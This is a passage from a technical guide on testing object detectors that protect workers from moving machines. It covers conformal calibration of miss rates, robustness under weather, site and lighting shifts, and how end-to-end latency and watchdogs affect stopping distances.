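| DETR, trained further | 0.42 | 1.61 | 3.36 |
| DiffusionDet, as supplied | 0.45 | 1.53 | 3.22 |

YOLOv5m needed the smallest margins in the third column because it output few boxes and placed them accurately, and that column ignores missed signals. The last column counts them, so boxes must be enlarged until they also cover the signals the model missed. Boxes 13 times as wide and as tall are useless for locating a signal. The two "impossible" results arose because some images had no boxes to enlarge.

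The guarantees mostly held on the test images, but the further-trained DETR failed to cover 12 percent of all signals, exceeding the 10 percent limit. The team divided individual images rather than whole lines between calibration and test, so the results are weak evidence of how well the guarantees would hold on an unfamiliar line.

### Conformal risk control for missed people

To limit missed people, the team has to calibrate the confidence threshold instead of the box size. Conformal risk control does this for any error measure that has a maximum and never increases as the threshold falls. For missed encounters, the steps are:

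1. Choose the tolerated average miss rate *α*.
2. Run the detector on *n* calibration encounters and count the misses at each threshold.
3. Add one imaginary miss, to allow for the worst outcome in the next encounter.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which (misses + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) is no more than *α*.

With 999 encounters and an *α* of 1 percent, the team may accept up to nine misses. The smallest miss rate the method can support with *n* encounters is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), or 0.1 percent here. If the detector never outputs a box for some people, even the lowest threshold may miss too many.

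This method appears to need only a third as much data as the rule of three, but its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average miss rate over many repetitions with new calibration data, so one unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold with a higher miss rate. After nine misses in 999 encounters, the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is about 1.6 percent, not 1 percent. A related method, Learn then Test, chooses a threshold that meets the limit with a stated probability, but it needs more data.

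Recent work extends the method to complete detectors. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) first calibrate the threshold, then the box margins and the list of possible classes. They tested YOLOv8x and DETR with 2,500 calibration images from COCO. Their main measures for setting the threshold only compare the number of boxes with the number of objects. Two boxes on a chair would therefore make up for two missed workers, so a safety team should use a measure that matches boxes to people. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) instead limits how often an alarm for the whole image fails to sound, which suits a machine that stops whenever it detects anybody.

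Thumm and colleagues used conformal prediction to draw a sphere around the predicted position of each of a worker's joints, with a target of 1 miss in 10,000. In the test, 1.6 in 10,000 joint positions lay outside their spheres. But each prediction covers 13 joints at ten moments, and in 1.3 percent of predictions at least one of these 130 positions lay outside its sphere. So a guarantee for single joints, boxes or frames can be far weaker for the whole person or encounter.

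For very low miss rates, conformal methods face the same shortage of data as other tests. A limit of 5 misses in 100 million encounters would require 20 million calibration encounters without a miss. According to the 2023 railway paper, conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach sufficiently low risks.

### When the calibration data stop matching

Conformal guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example must be equally likely before anyone looks at the data. Random draws from the same site and season meet this condition, but calibrating in summer and using the detector in winter violates it, because the new example is recognisably different from the calibration examples.

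In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a threshold for YOLOv8x on clear days so that it would miss at most 20 percent of objects per image on average. With that threshold, it missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Separate thresholds for night images brought the rate back to 20 percent but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, enough to stop any machine from moving. Separate thresholds also require the machine to recognise the current condition, and their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog.

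A team can use theory to work out how much a guarantee weakens when conditions change, but only if it knows how far the new conditions differ from the old, and it seldom does. It can at least recalibrate with data from the new conditions.

Video frames break exchangeability even when conditions stay the same, because frames from one encounter resemble each other more closely than they resemble frames of the next worker. If a calibration set has 900 frames from 30 encounters, counting every frame in the formula would give a lowest supportable miss rate of 1 in 901. With one result per encounter, *n* is 30, and the lowest rate the data can support is 1 in 31, or 3.2 percent.

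## Testing under conditions that differ from the training data

A measured miss rate may no longer be accurate after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the images a detector receives in operation. The evaluator has to find out which shifts the machine will encounter and how severe each can become before the detector misses too many people.

### Kinds of shift

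| Shift | Examples | How to reproduce it in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | Fog, rain, snow, low sun, darkness | Record in real weather, dim the lamps |
| Camera and mounting | Dirt, lost focus, a new lens, a higher or tilted camera | Soil a cover glass, change the lens, move the mount |
| Place and season | A new site, bare trees, snow on the ground | Record at sites and in months absent from the training data |
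| Clothing and posture | Rainwear, hoods, crouching, lying | Stage encounters with volunteers and dummies |
| New objects | An unfamiliar vehicle, a load that hides its carrier | Place the object in the machine's path and check whether it stops |

Reflective clothing under headlights is best tested with the whole vehicle.

The remedy depends on what has changed. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, distinguishes three types of data shift. In covariate shift, the images change, such as when night falls, but the correct labels for a given image stay the same, so the team needs test images of the new condition. In label shift, some objects become more or less frequent but look the same, and the team can reweight its existing results. In concept shift, the correct labels for a given image change. For example, if a site decides that its trucks need not stop for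 drivers in closed cabs, the team has to relabel its test set.

Image defects that look similar can have different causes. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) trace image degradation to four stages: the surroundings, the lens and sensor, the camera's image processing, and the transfer of the data. Poor focus, camera movement and noise-reduction software all produce blur, but a detector that copes with one kind may fail on another.

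### Testing a triggering condition in steps

The team first lists the triggering conditions. It can start with the hazard analysis and the slices with the most misses, then go through the four stages to find causes it has overlooked, such as a slipping focus ring.

For each condition, the team records matched pairs of encounters that differ only in that condition. Suppose volunteers cross a truck's path 400 times under bright lamps, then repeat every crossing under dim ones with the same clothes, posture and route. The detector misses 6 bright crossings and 18 dim ones. It misses both crossings in 4 pairs, only the dim one in 14 and only the bright one in 2. If the light made no difference, the chance that at least 14 of the 16 unshared misses would be under dim lamps is about 2 in 1,000. Without matching, the team would need more encounters to separate the effect of light from differences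 between people and routes.

The team then raises the severity in steps, using a unit they can measure on site, such as lux for light or metres of visibility for fog. "Foggy" is too vague, because the effect of fog grows with distance. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance over which a light beam fades to 5 percent of its original intensity. With a visibility of 100 metres, a worker 10 metres away keeps 74 percent of the normal contrast with the background, and one 50 metres away keeps 22 percent. A forklift might work safely in such fog, but a train's camera would not see a person 300 metres down the line.

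At each step, the team reports recall, the number of encounters and the false alarms. In the next example, the truck may miss at most 1 percent of encounters, and the team stages 628 encounters per step.

| Light | Missed encounters | Recall | 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 0 | 100% | 0.5% | Yes |
| 100 lux | 1 | 99.8% | 0.8% | Yes |
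| 50 lux | 2 | 99.7% | 1.0% | Yes |
| 20 lux | 9 | 98.6% | 2.5% | No |

The ODD must end at 50 lux, although a recall of 98.6 percent at 20 lux would be excellent on a benchmark. If the truck's light meter can read 20 percent too high, the truck should stop relying on the detector when the reading drops below 60 lux. The team tests the steps from easiest to hardest and stops at the first failure, so it can keep the chance of wrongly accepting any step at 5 percent without dividing that 5 percent among the steps.

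A detector may pass separate tests in rain and at dusk but fail when it rains at dusk. The team should therefore also test these conditions together, with each set to the last level the detector passed when that condition was tested alone.

*Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (Feng, Hamilton-Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that warns blind pedestrians of construction sites. The researchers tested it at seven sites, at distances of 2 to 10 metres and viewing angles of 0 to 75 degrees. Overall accuracy was 88.6 percent, but the results for each distance and angle are more useful. The system recognised every site from 2 to 4 metres at all angles. At 10 metres and angles up to 15 degrees, it recognised six of the seven.

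### Benchmarks for changed conditions

Public benchmarks can suggest where a detector is weak before the team stages its own trials. COCO-C applies 15 synthetic corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, snow and image compression, to COCO's validation images at five severity levels. The published score is usually the average over all corruptions and severity levels. According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), YOLOv8s's mAP falls from 46.1 on clean images to 25.5 on COCO-C, and YOLOv5s's falls from 39.8 to 19.9. The paper's training method raised YOLOv8s's mAP to 27.0 on corrupted images but lowered it to 45.0 on clean ones.

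Becker and colleagues built a larger set, COCO-Degradation, with 59 kinds of degradation, including lens obstruction, a damaged focus motor and memory faults. They tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested the same four families on a mixture of corruptions, and the mAP of all four fell steadily as severity rose.

Severity levels from different tools are not comparable. Becker and colleagues measured how much each level changed the images. Level 1 of one tool's "Gaussian blur" was about as strong as level 3 of another's by two of their three measures. Some operations, such as one tool's "color shift", produced no measurable change at any level. Another operation warped the image without moving the label boxes, so correct detections could count as misses. A team using such a tool should look at the altered images and measure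 the change before interpreting the scores.

COCO-O uses real pictures instead. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, searched the web for combinations such as "cartoon + dog" and drew boxes around 26,624 objects in 6,782 images. The images fall into six groups: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. To separate robustness from general accuracy, the researchers fitted a line to the scores of 11 older detectors and defined

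effective robustness = COCO-O mAP − 0.45 × COCO mAP.

A detector that scores 50 on COCO and 25 on COCO-O has an effective robustness of 2.5, so its score drops less than the older detectors' results would predict. Researchers also test runtime monitors on COCO-O.

In *RT-DETR-World*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that a small real-time model that finds objects from written class names scored 34.9 on COCO-O, 7.6 points above a large YOLO-World model. Only the benchmark's 961 weather images are directly relevant to a machine in safety-critical use, and the overall average does not show how much of the lead comes from those images rather than from others, such as tattoos.

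A detector's rank on COCO may not hold on other datasets. *RF-DETR* (2025) reports that D-FINE, which its developers tuned extensively on COCO's validation images, scored below its predecessor RT-DETR on RF100-VL, a collection of datasets from varied fields.

Driving datasets include images taken in actual bad weather. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and tested them on ACDC, which contains fog, rain, snow and night scenes from Switzerland. For YOLO11m, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell by about 24 percent in rain and in snow and by 54 percent at night. The largest night-time drop among the five detectors was 63 percent.

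YOLO11m's score did not drop in fog, but this is weak evidence that fog is harmless. The clear images come from a different country and camera, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fog. The score also gives four classes equal weight, although the fog images contain only 23 buses and 238 people. Matched clear and foggy images from the same roads would isolate the effect of weather, and a separate recall for people would be more useful to a safety team than the average score. The newest YOLO model in any of these robustness tests is YOLO11, so a team that uses YOLO26 has to run the benchmarks itself.

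### How far synthetic weather predicts real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares segmentation models' scores on synthetic corruptions at severity level 3 with their scores on ACDC. Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel, so the results apply to detectors only by analogy.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
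|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic snow predicted well which models cope best with real snow. Synthetic fog predicted the real fog results poorly, and less well than synthetic frost did. The weak result for night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. That may be true for ranking models, but a high correlation does not show how many more people a detector will miss, because two models can keep their order while both perform far worse in real snow than in synthetic snow.

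Realistic-looking synthetic weather does not establish that test results will hold in real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its synthetic rain and snow to match real photographs on selected measures of appearance. The paper acknowledges that this does not test whether the models would rank in the same order in real weather.

Results also depend heavily on the target and the density of the fog. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) adds fog to images of drones, which are small and have little contrast with the sky. In the densest fog, YOLOv5m's mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 0.956 to 0.048. Training with foggy images raised the score in moderate fog from 0.229 to 0.829. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that such training also helped three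 YOLO11 models, and their scores then varied less between fog levels. Both papers measured the gain on synthetic fog, so part of the gain may be specific to the fog generator.

Agnihotri and colleagues' 15 corruptions do not include dirt on the lens. A team can test real dirt cheaply by putting a clear plate in front of the camera, adding mud or dust from the site in steps, and recording the same encounters with a clean plate for comparison. Synthetic corruptions can help the team choose which conditions to test first, but the ODD limit should be based on tests in real fog, rain and dirt.

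### Adding night images to the training data

Once a test reveals a weakness, developers usually add training images of the difficult condition. To measure the effect of doing this for night scenes, Xu trained YOLOv5s on 40,000 images from BDD100K, varied the share of night images, and tested each version only on night images. The last column shows the result after Xu added artificial night scenes that a generative model had made from day photographs.

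| Night images in training | mAP at night (IoU 0.5) | With generated night images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% | 37.9% |
| 5,000 | 41.9% | 44.3% |
| 10,000 | 43.4% | 45.5% |
| 15,000 | 44.1% | 45.4% |
| 20,000 | 45.5% | 45.7% |

Without generated images, adding night images raised the score by 13.7 points, and the first 5,000 accounted for 10.1 of those points. Those 5,000 also helped more than generated images alone. Xu trained each version with the same random seed, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance. The scores, which cover ten classes of road object, level off at about 45 percent, so more images of a condition will not necessarily bring a detector within its limit.

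Xu also used a statistical test to compare the training images with the night images. The average p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.15 after Xu added the generated images, which Xu takes as evidence of a smaller shift. But a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not find a clear difference between samples of 1,000 images from each set. A team can use such a test to detect that its images have changed, but not as a substitute for counting the people the detector misses.

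### Deciding where a limit still applies

A team that meets its error limit in dry weather needs a rule for deciding whether the result still holds in rain. The October 2026 lidar study, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, proposes one. Its detector combines four neural networks that find cars in laser scans. A detection is uncertain when the networks give different positions for a car or low confidence that it exists, and the software rejects detections whose uncertainty is above a set threshold. The error limit applies to the share of wrong detections among those the software accepts.

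The researchers chose a threshold in one condition, such as short distance, and applied it unchanged in another, such as long distance. They classed the target as "applicable" in the new condition if the whole confidence interval for the error rate lay below the limit, "not applicable" if it all lay above, and "not determined" otherwise.

On KITTI, 34 percent of nearby detections were wrong, compared with 76 percent of distant ones, and the uncertainty score was worse at separating correct from wrong detections at a distance. In rain, the score separated them as well as before, but with a threshold chosen in clear weather, the average share of wrong detections per frame rose from 9 to 17 percent. A threshold can therefore stop working even when the score still separates correct from wrong detections well. The thresholds that kept errors below 1 percent after a change of condition accepted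 at most 29 percent of the correctly detected cars. These results assume that frames are independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

The study's lidar numbers do not apply to cameras. Lidar supplies its own light, while a camera depends on daylight or lamps, and the study's weather comparison excluded night scenes. Rain scatters laser pulses, but it affects a camera through drops on the lens, reflections and lower contrast. A real-time camera detector also usually runs as a single network, so a team cannot measure disagreement between networks. A camera team can still apply the decision rule directly to missed encounters.

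Suppose the limit is 1 percent. The team fixes the confidence threshold in dry weather, then records 400 independent encounters in rain.

| Missed in rain | 95 percent interval for the miss rate | Verdict | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.9% | The detector meets the limit | Allow operation in rain with this threshold |
| 3 | 0.2 to 2.2% | Not determined | Treat rain as unverified and record more encounters |
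| 12 | 1.6 to 5.2% | The detector exceeds the limit | Set a separate threshold for rain, exclude rain from the ODD or add other protection |

A test with fewer than 368 encounters cannot give the first verdict, even if the detector misses none of them. If the team sets a separate threshold for rain, its calculation has to include the errors in the machine's rain signal.

### Workers seen from the ground and from a crane

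Two studies of detecting construction workers illustrate how much results can depend on the camera and the test. In *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification*, Adil, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained YOLO11n, the smallest YOLO11 model, on public site photographs, apparently taken mostly from the ground. The model detected 87.5 percent of the workers in the test images, and 85.6 percent of the boxes it labeled "worker" were correct.

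Wang, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Bird's-eye view safety monitoring for the construction top under the tower crane*, used 858 images from a camera on a tower crane in Hong Kong. Three YOLOv5 models reached an mAP for people of only 0.42 to 0.54 at an IoU of 0.5. These values are not directly comparable with the 87.5 percent, which is recall, but Adil and colleagues also report an mAP of 0.905 for workers at the same IoU. Because the studies also differ in their models, training images and sites, the gap in mAP does not measure the effect of the overhead view alone.

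Much of the difficulty came from image size. The crane camera's pictures are 5,472 pixels wide, and an average worker in the test set measures 74 by 88 pixels. Shrinking the picture to 640 pixels wide reduces that worker to about 9 by 10 pixels. A box of the right size but shifted three pixels sideways then has an IoU of about 0.5, on the border between a hit and a miss. YOLOv8m scored 0.63 at a width of 640 pixels and 0.81 at 1,280 pixels, where the average worker is about 17 by 21 pixels. A team with an overhead camera should therefore test several input sizes before attributing poor results to the viewpoint.

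Neither study measures performance at a new site. Adil and colleagues set aside a tenth of their pooled images for testing but did not reserve any site for it, and Wang and colleagues took their training and test images from the same housing project.

### Testing on a site held out from training

To measure the effect of a new site, the team needs to reserve one before training begins:

1. Keep every image from the reserved site out of training, model selection and the choice of confidence threshold.
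2. Install the intended camera there at the height and angle planned for operation.
3. Stage the same encounters at the reserved site and, on later days, at a site the detector knows. Use the same distances, postures, clothing and loads.
4. Run the finished detector on both sets and report missed encounters for each distance and posture.

If the detector misses 6 of 600 encounters at the familiar site and 30 of 600 at the new one, its miss rate has risen from 1 to 5 percent. Breaking down the misses by distance and location can show where to look for the cause. Extra misses at long distance suggest a problem with image size or contrast, while extra misses in one corner of the site may come from the background or lighting there.

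A team with recordings from five sites can train the detector five times, each time leaving out a different site and testing on it. The team should report all five results, because the average can look acceptable even when the detector fails at one site. This procedure evaluates the training method, so the final detector, which is trained on all five sites, still needs to be tested at a sixth.

The number of sites also limits what the team can conclude, however many encounters it records at each. If the detector meets its limit at all five reserved sites, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of similar sites where it would fail is still 45 percent. Lowering that bound to 5 percent would take 59 sites without a failure. Most teams don't have access to that many, so they should test the detector at each new site before anyone relies on it there.

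## Measuring delay on the hardware that will be used

A detector can find every worker and still fail to protect them if its output reaches the brakes too late. The team therefore has to measure the machine's total delay, from light reaching the camera to the brakes engaging, with the computer, software and settings it will use on site.

### From light on the sensor to the brakes

The delay builds up in seven steps:

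1. The camera exposes an image and reads it off the sensor. If a person appears just after one exposure, nothing happens until the next.
2. A cable or radio link carries the image to the computer, which decodes it if it is compressed.
3. Preprocessing resizes the image and converts the pixels into the numbers the network expects.
4. The network runs, a step called inference.
5. NMS removes duplicate boxes, unless the team uses the NMS-free branch.
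6. The tracker links the boxes to earlier ones, and the decision software checks whether the stopping rule is met.
7. A command travels to the brake controller, and the brakes build up force.

Jocher and colleagues report times of 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds for YOLO26 on a T4, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. These times essentially cover step 4. The same models take 39 to 526 milliseconds on an Intel server processor.

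Benchmark timings also leave out variation. *RiO-DETR* (2026), which presents another real-time detector, obtained its T4 times by reserving memory in advance, running the model 50 times to warm up, then running it 1,000 times back to back and dividing the total time by 1,000. If 999 runs took 5 milliseconds each and one took 100, this method would give about 5.1 milliseconds.

*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) reports timings for nearly the whole chain on a miniature car. The car's camera sends images by Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, where a neural network chooses the steering and speed. The network isn't an object detector, but the images and commands pass through similar steps. The times in the table are in milliseconds and cover 528 images.

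| Stage | Median | 95th percentile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to computer | 27.4 | 30.6 | 44.1 |
| Decoding | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Waiting for the network | 13.0 | 26.3 | 74.8 |
| Inference | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Command to the car | 3.4 | 65.6 | 234.6 |
| Command to motor | 7.4 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| Whole chain | 59.5 | 118.7 | 308.1 |

Inference took about 4 percent of the median total. The Wi-Fi link delayed the slowest commands, and a faster detection model would not shorten that delay. The stage percentiles sum to 137 milliseconds, which does not match the total's percentile, so a team has to time the whole chain for each image.

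Inference takes a larger share of the time when a large model runs on a small computer. In *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed*, Turkcan (2026) ran YOLO11x on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small embedded computer, and inference took 21.3 of the 30.1 milliseconds of processing. Turkcan estimates that the camera adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, or 150 to 200 with buffering, slow decoding and an overheated computer. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) attributes about 120 of the roughly 500 milliseconds of delay in a remotely driven vehicle to the camera, and about 270 to the steering mechanism and its controller.

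Moving data inside the computer can also take longer than the calculation. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran YOLO26n on an accelerator card that took 9.0 milliseconds to run the network and 21.8 milliseconds to send the raw output back to the main processor. Adding processor cores did not help because all the cores shared one connection.

### What delay costs in metres

Suppose a warehouse truck travels at 3 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Once the brakes engage, it needs 3² ÷ (2 × 2) = 2.25 metres to stop. Until then it moves at full speed, so each 100 milliseconds of delay adds 0.3 metres. At 10 images per second, a stopping rule that requires four more images after the first detection adds another 1.2 metres.

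A delay budget gives each step an allowance:

| Step | Allowance | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image | 100 ms | 0.30 m |
| Exposure, readout and transfer | 70 ms | 0.21 m |
| Preprocessing, inference and NMS | 30 ms | 0.09 m |
| Four more images | 400 ms | 1.20 m |
| Tracking and decision | 10 ms | 0.03 m |
| Command to the brakes | 10 ms | 0.03 m |
| Brakes build up force | 180 ms | 0.54 m |
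| Total | 800 ms | 2.40 m |

The truck therefore stops 4.65 metres from where it was when the person appeared. Reducing the network's running time to zero would save less than 9 centimetres. Waiting for two more images instead of four would save 60 centimetres but would cause more false stops. A camera that takes 30 images per second would save a metre if the computer could process them at that rate, but successive images would be more alike, so a false detection would be more likely to appear in all five.

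The person may also be walking towards the truck. The delay and the braking together last 2.3 seconds, in which someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.68 metres. The detector must then report people while they are still at least 8.33 metres away, and each 100 milliseconds of delay adds 0.46 metres to that distance.

Machine builders calculate such distances with ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

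*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*DS + *Z*.

- *S* is the separation distance, which Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* says may not be less than 100 millimetres.
- *K* is the speed at which the body approaches, usually 1.6 metres per second for walking.
- *T* is the time from detection until the dangerous movement ends.
- *D*DS is how far a person can reach towards the hazard before the device responds.
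- *Z* covers additional allowances, such as measurement error or worn brakes.

For the truck, *K* × *T* is the 3.68 metres the person travels. According to Pilz, the calculation must now also include any movement of the danger point towards the person, which here is the 4.65 metres the truck travels. If *D*DS and *Z* total 1.2 metres, the required distance is about 9.5 metres. The standard gives clear positioning rules for light barriers, light curtains and flat-scanning lasers, so German accident insurers offer guidance for 3D camera systems in DGUV's *Fachbereich AKTUELL FBHM-072*.

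Delay also makes detection harder, because the detector has to find people further away. A worker who appears 100 pixels tall at 5 metres appears about 50 pixels tall at 10 metres, and detectors miss small figures more often.

### Why rare delays matter more than the average

An output that arrives after the deadline counts as a miss, however accurate its boxes are. The truck with a driver is allowed to miss 5 people in 100,000 encounters. If the system is too late in 10 of those encounters, lateness alone causes twice the permitted number of misses, even though the average delay barely changes.

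Crowded scenes can increase delay. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, explains that non-maximum suppression (NMS) takes longer when it receives more candidate boxes. A low confidence threshold reduces misses but lets in more candidates, which can slow the system down. The team should therefore time the detector at the threshold it will use in operation. Chakrabarty describes the NMS-free branch of YOLO26 as taking constant time however many objects are in view, but this does not apply to the software that processes its output. In *TrackFlood* (2026), deliberately flooding NMS-free detectors with false objects made tracking take up to 2.2 times as long in dense scenes.

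Other programs may slow the detector by using the same processor. *DaDe* (2022) ran additional copies of a detector on one GPU, and the mean delay rose from 24 to 40 milliseconds. At 30 images per second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds, so the detector could no longer finish each one before the next arrived. A timing test must include every program the machine will run in use, including logging and video recording.

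Heat can force a processor to slow down. Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *CucumberVision at the Edge*, ran a YOLO26n system for measuring cucumbers on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, without a fan. During 30 minutes of continuous work in a room at 21 °C, the processor got no hotter than 53 °C, well below the 80 °C at which it slows down. They had not tested it in a hot greenhouse, and a sealed box on a truck may get even hotter. Lower power settings can also slow detection. Switching a Jetson Orin Nano from 15 to 7 watts made detection take about 1.5 times as long, though the measurements were identical.

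Dropped images cause the longest gaps. The miniature car was set to process 10 images per second but recorded only 7.5 to 7.9, and the longest gap in each session ranged from 0.4 to 1.04 seconds. In 1.04 seconds, the warehouse truck would travel 3.1 metres without new information.

### How to measure rare delays

Software timestamps usually start after the exposure, so they understate the delay. Couto and colleagues pointed their camera at a millisecond clock on a screen and measured a delay of 65 milliseconds from camera to computer, compared with 27 by timestamp. The difference includes the screen's own delay, so it is only an upper limit on exposure and readout time. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) also filmed a time code, on a robot arm, and found a timestamp offset of 17.7 milliseconds and a readout time of 32.8 milliseconds.

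A team can place a screen in front of the camera that shows an empty aisle and, at random moments, a worker. A light sensor on the screen records when the worker appears, which keeps the screen's delay out of the measurement, and a pressure sensor records when the brakes respond. The timing must be random so that the test includes the wait for the camera's next image. Connecting both sensors to one recorder avoids the drift between separate clocks, which Couto and colleagues had to correct for. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) synchronised the two computers on a waste-collecting boat at start-up. They include careful handling of delays and timestamps among the lessons of their field trials.

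The rule of three applies to late outputs as it does to misses. From the 528 images of the miniature car, for example, a team can claim with 95 percent confidence only that at most about 0.6 percent of delays exceed the longest one measured, 308 milliseconds. Even this assumes that delays are independent, and they tend to cluster when the processor is hot or the network is busy. Timing trials are quick, however. At one every two seconds, 60,000 trials take 33 hours, and the team should spread them over hot days, busy shifts and crowded scenes.

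Delays in use can be longer than any measured in testing, and fitting a curve to the measurements does not reliably predict them. Zhang, Machida and Carnevali (2026), in *Input Resolution Matters*, timed YOLO11n on a Jetson Orin NX with 560 images at each of several sizes. For images of 640 × 640 pixels, the three stages inside the detector software took a total of 26 milliseconds on average. If the stage times vary independently and follow normal distributions, their standard deviations imply that only one delay in a million exceeds about 35 milliseconds. That prediction also assumes that rare delays have the same causes as ordinary ones, but a stalled connection or an overheated processor can cause long delays too. The measurements excluded the time taken to load the images.

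### What a watchdog does

A watchdog is an independent timer that puts the machine into a safe state if no new signal arrives in time. On the miniature car, it sets the target speed to zero after 500 milliseconds without a new command. It triggered during the longest gap in the images, and the car coasted until they resumed. The car had no collisions in 12 sessions, but it was moving at only 0.15 metres per second. A truck moving at 3 metres per second would travel 1.5 metres before the same watchdog reacted.

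The watchdog gives the team a known delay to use in the distance calculation, in place of an unknown one. It should check the age of the image behind each output, because a program can keep sending commands on schedule even when they are based on an old image. The miniature car's computer, for example, makes 10 decisions a second but sends the latest one 50 times a second. During brief camera timeouts, it held the last safe command. A truck should brake instead if that command was to drive on.

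A shorter time limit on the watchdog reduces the stopping distance but causes more false stops. Suppose the limit is 300 milliseconds and one gap in 10,000 is longer. At 10 images per second, an eight-hour shift has 288,000 gaps, so the truck would stop needlessly about 29 times. The team would then have to make the system's timing more regular or allow more stopping distance. The watchdog also can't catch a wrong result that arrives on time, such as a report that an occupied aisle is empty.

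### Scoring outputs when they arrive

Ordinary tests compare each output with the image it came from, so they don't measure the error caused by objects moving during processing. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) introduced a method for street video, called streaming evaluation, that includes this error. At every new image, the test compares the latest finished output with the true boxes in that image. Streaming AP is the average precision calculated this way.

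Suppose a pedestrian is 60 pixels wide and moves sideways at 200 pixels per second. A perfect box that arrives 100 milliseconds late is 20 pixels off, which lowers its IoU from 1 to 0.5. A slightly less accurate detector that takes 50 milliseconds can therefore score higher. Li and colleagues found that streaming accuracy is highest at a compromise between speed and accuracy.

They also found that a detector can sometimes reduce delay by waiting. Suppose images arrive every 100 milliseconds and processing each one takes 190. If the detector finishes its first image and immediately starts on the latest one available, that image is already 90 milliseconds old, and the result is 280 milliseconds out of date when it arrives. If the detector instead waits 10 milliseconds for a new image, the result is only 190 milliseconds out of date.

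Later work used faster detectors. *StreamYOLO* (2022) notes that if a detector always finishes before the next image arrives, the test compares its output with that next image, so developers can train it to predict where objects will be one image later. This advantage depends on the hardware. With the 40-millisecond delay in *DaDe*, some outputs were compared with the image after next. A streaming score therefore applies only to the detector on the computer where it was measured.

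Recent studies add delay to complete systems in simulation. Couto and colleagues delayed the images sent to a simulated car by up to 300 milliseconds. The car completed all four routes, but on the most sensitive one its average distance from the correct path grew from 2.5 to more than 11 centimetres once the delay exceeded 150 milliseconds. Turkcan tested delays of up to 500 milliseconds in 24 scripted encounters between cyclists and pedestrians. The software compensated by using each tracked person's latest speed to predict their position. For realistic camera delays, this kept the average warning time above the 1.87 seconds that a distracted pedestrian needs to react. Including acceleration made the predictions worse because it amplified measurement noise. This method also can't compensate for delay when a worker has just stepped out from behind a rack, because there is no existing track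 to predict from.

For a safety test, streaming AP has the same weakness as mAP, because its average includes objects that don't affect what the machine should do. The team should keep counting missed encounters and account for the delays measured on the real computer in the deadline.

### How export changes accuracy and speed

Developers usually train a detector with 32-bit numbers (FP32) and then export it to a format for the machine's processor. Many also quantise it, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save time and memory. FP16 uses 16 bits, and INT8 uses 8, which allows only 256 different values.

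Converting a detector to FP16 often changes its detections little. On the Jetson Orin Nano, converting YOLO26n to FP16 cut detection time from 120 to 46 milliseconds, and the boxes moved by less than a pixel on average. However, Kaur and colleagues tested it on 50 images of seven easily visible cucumbers, so their result is weak evidence about detecting half-hidden people whose scores lie close to the threshold.

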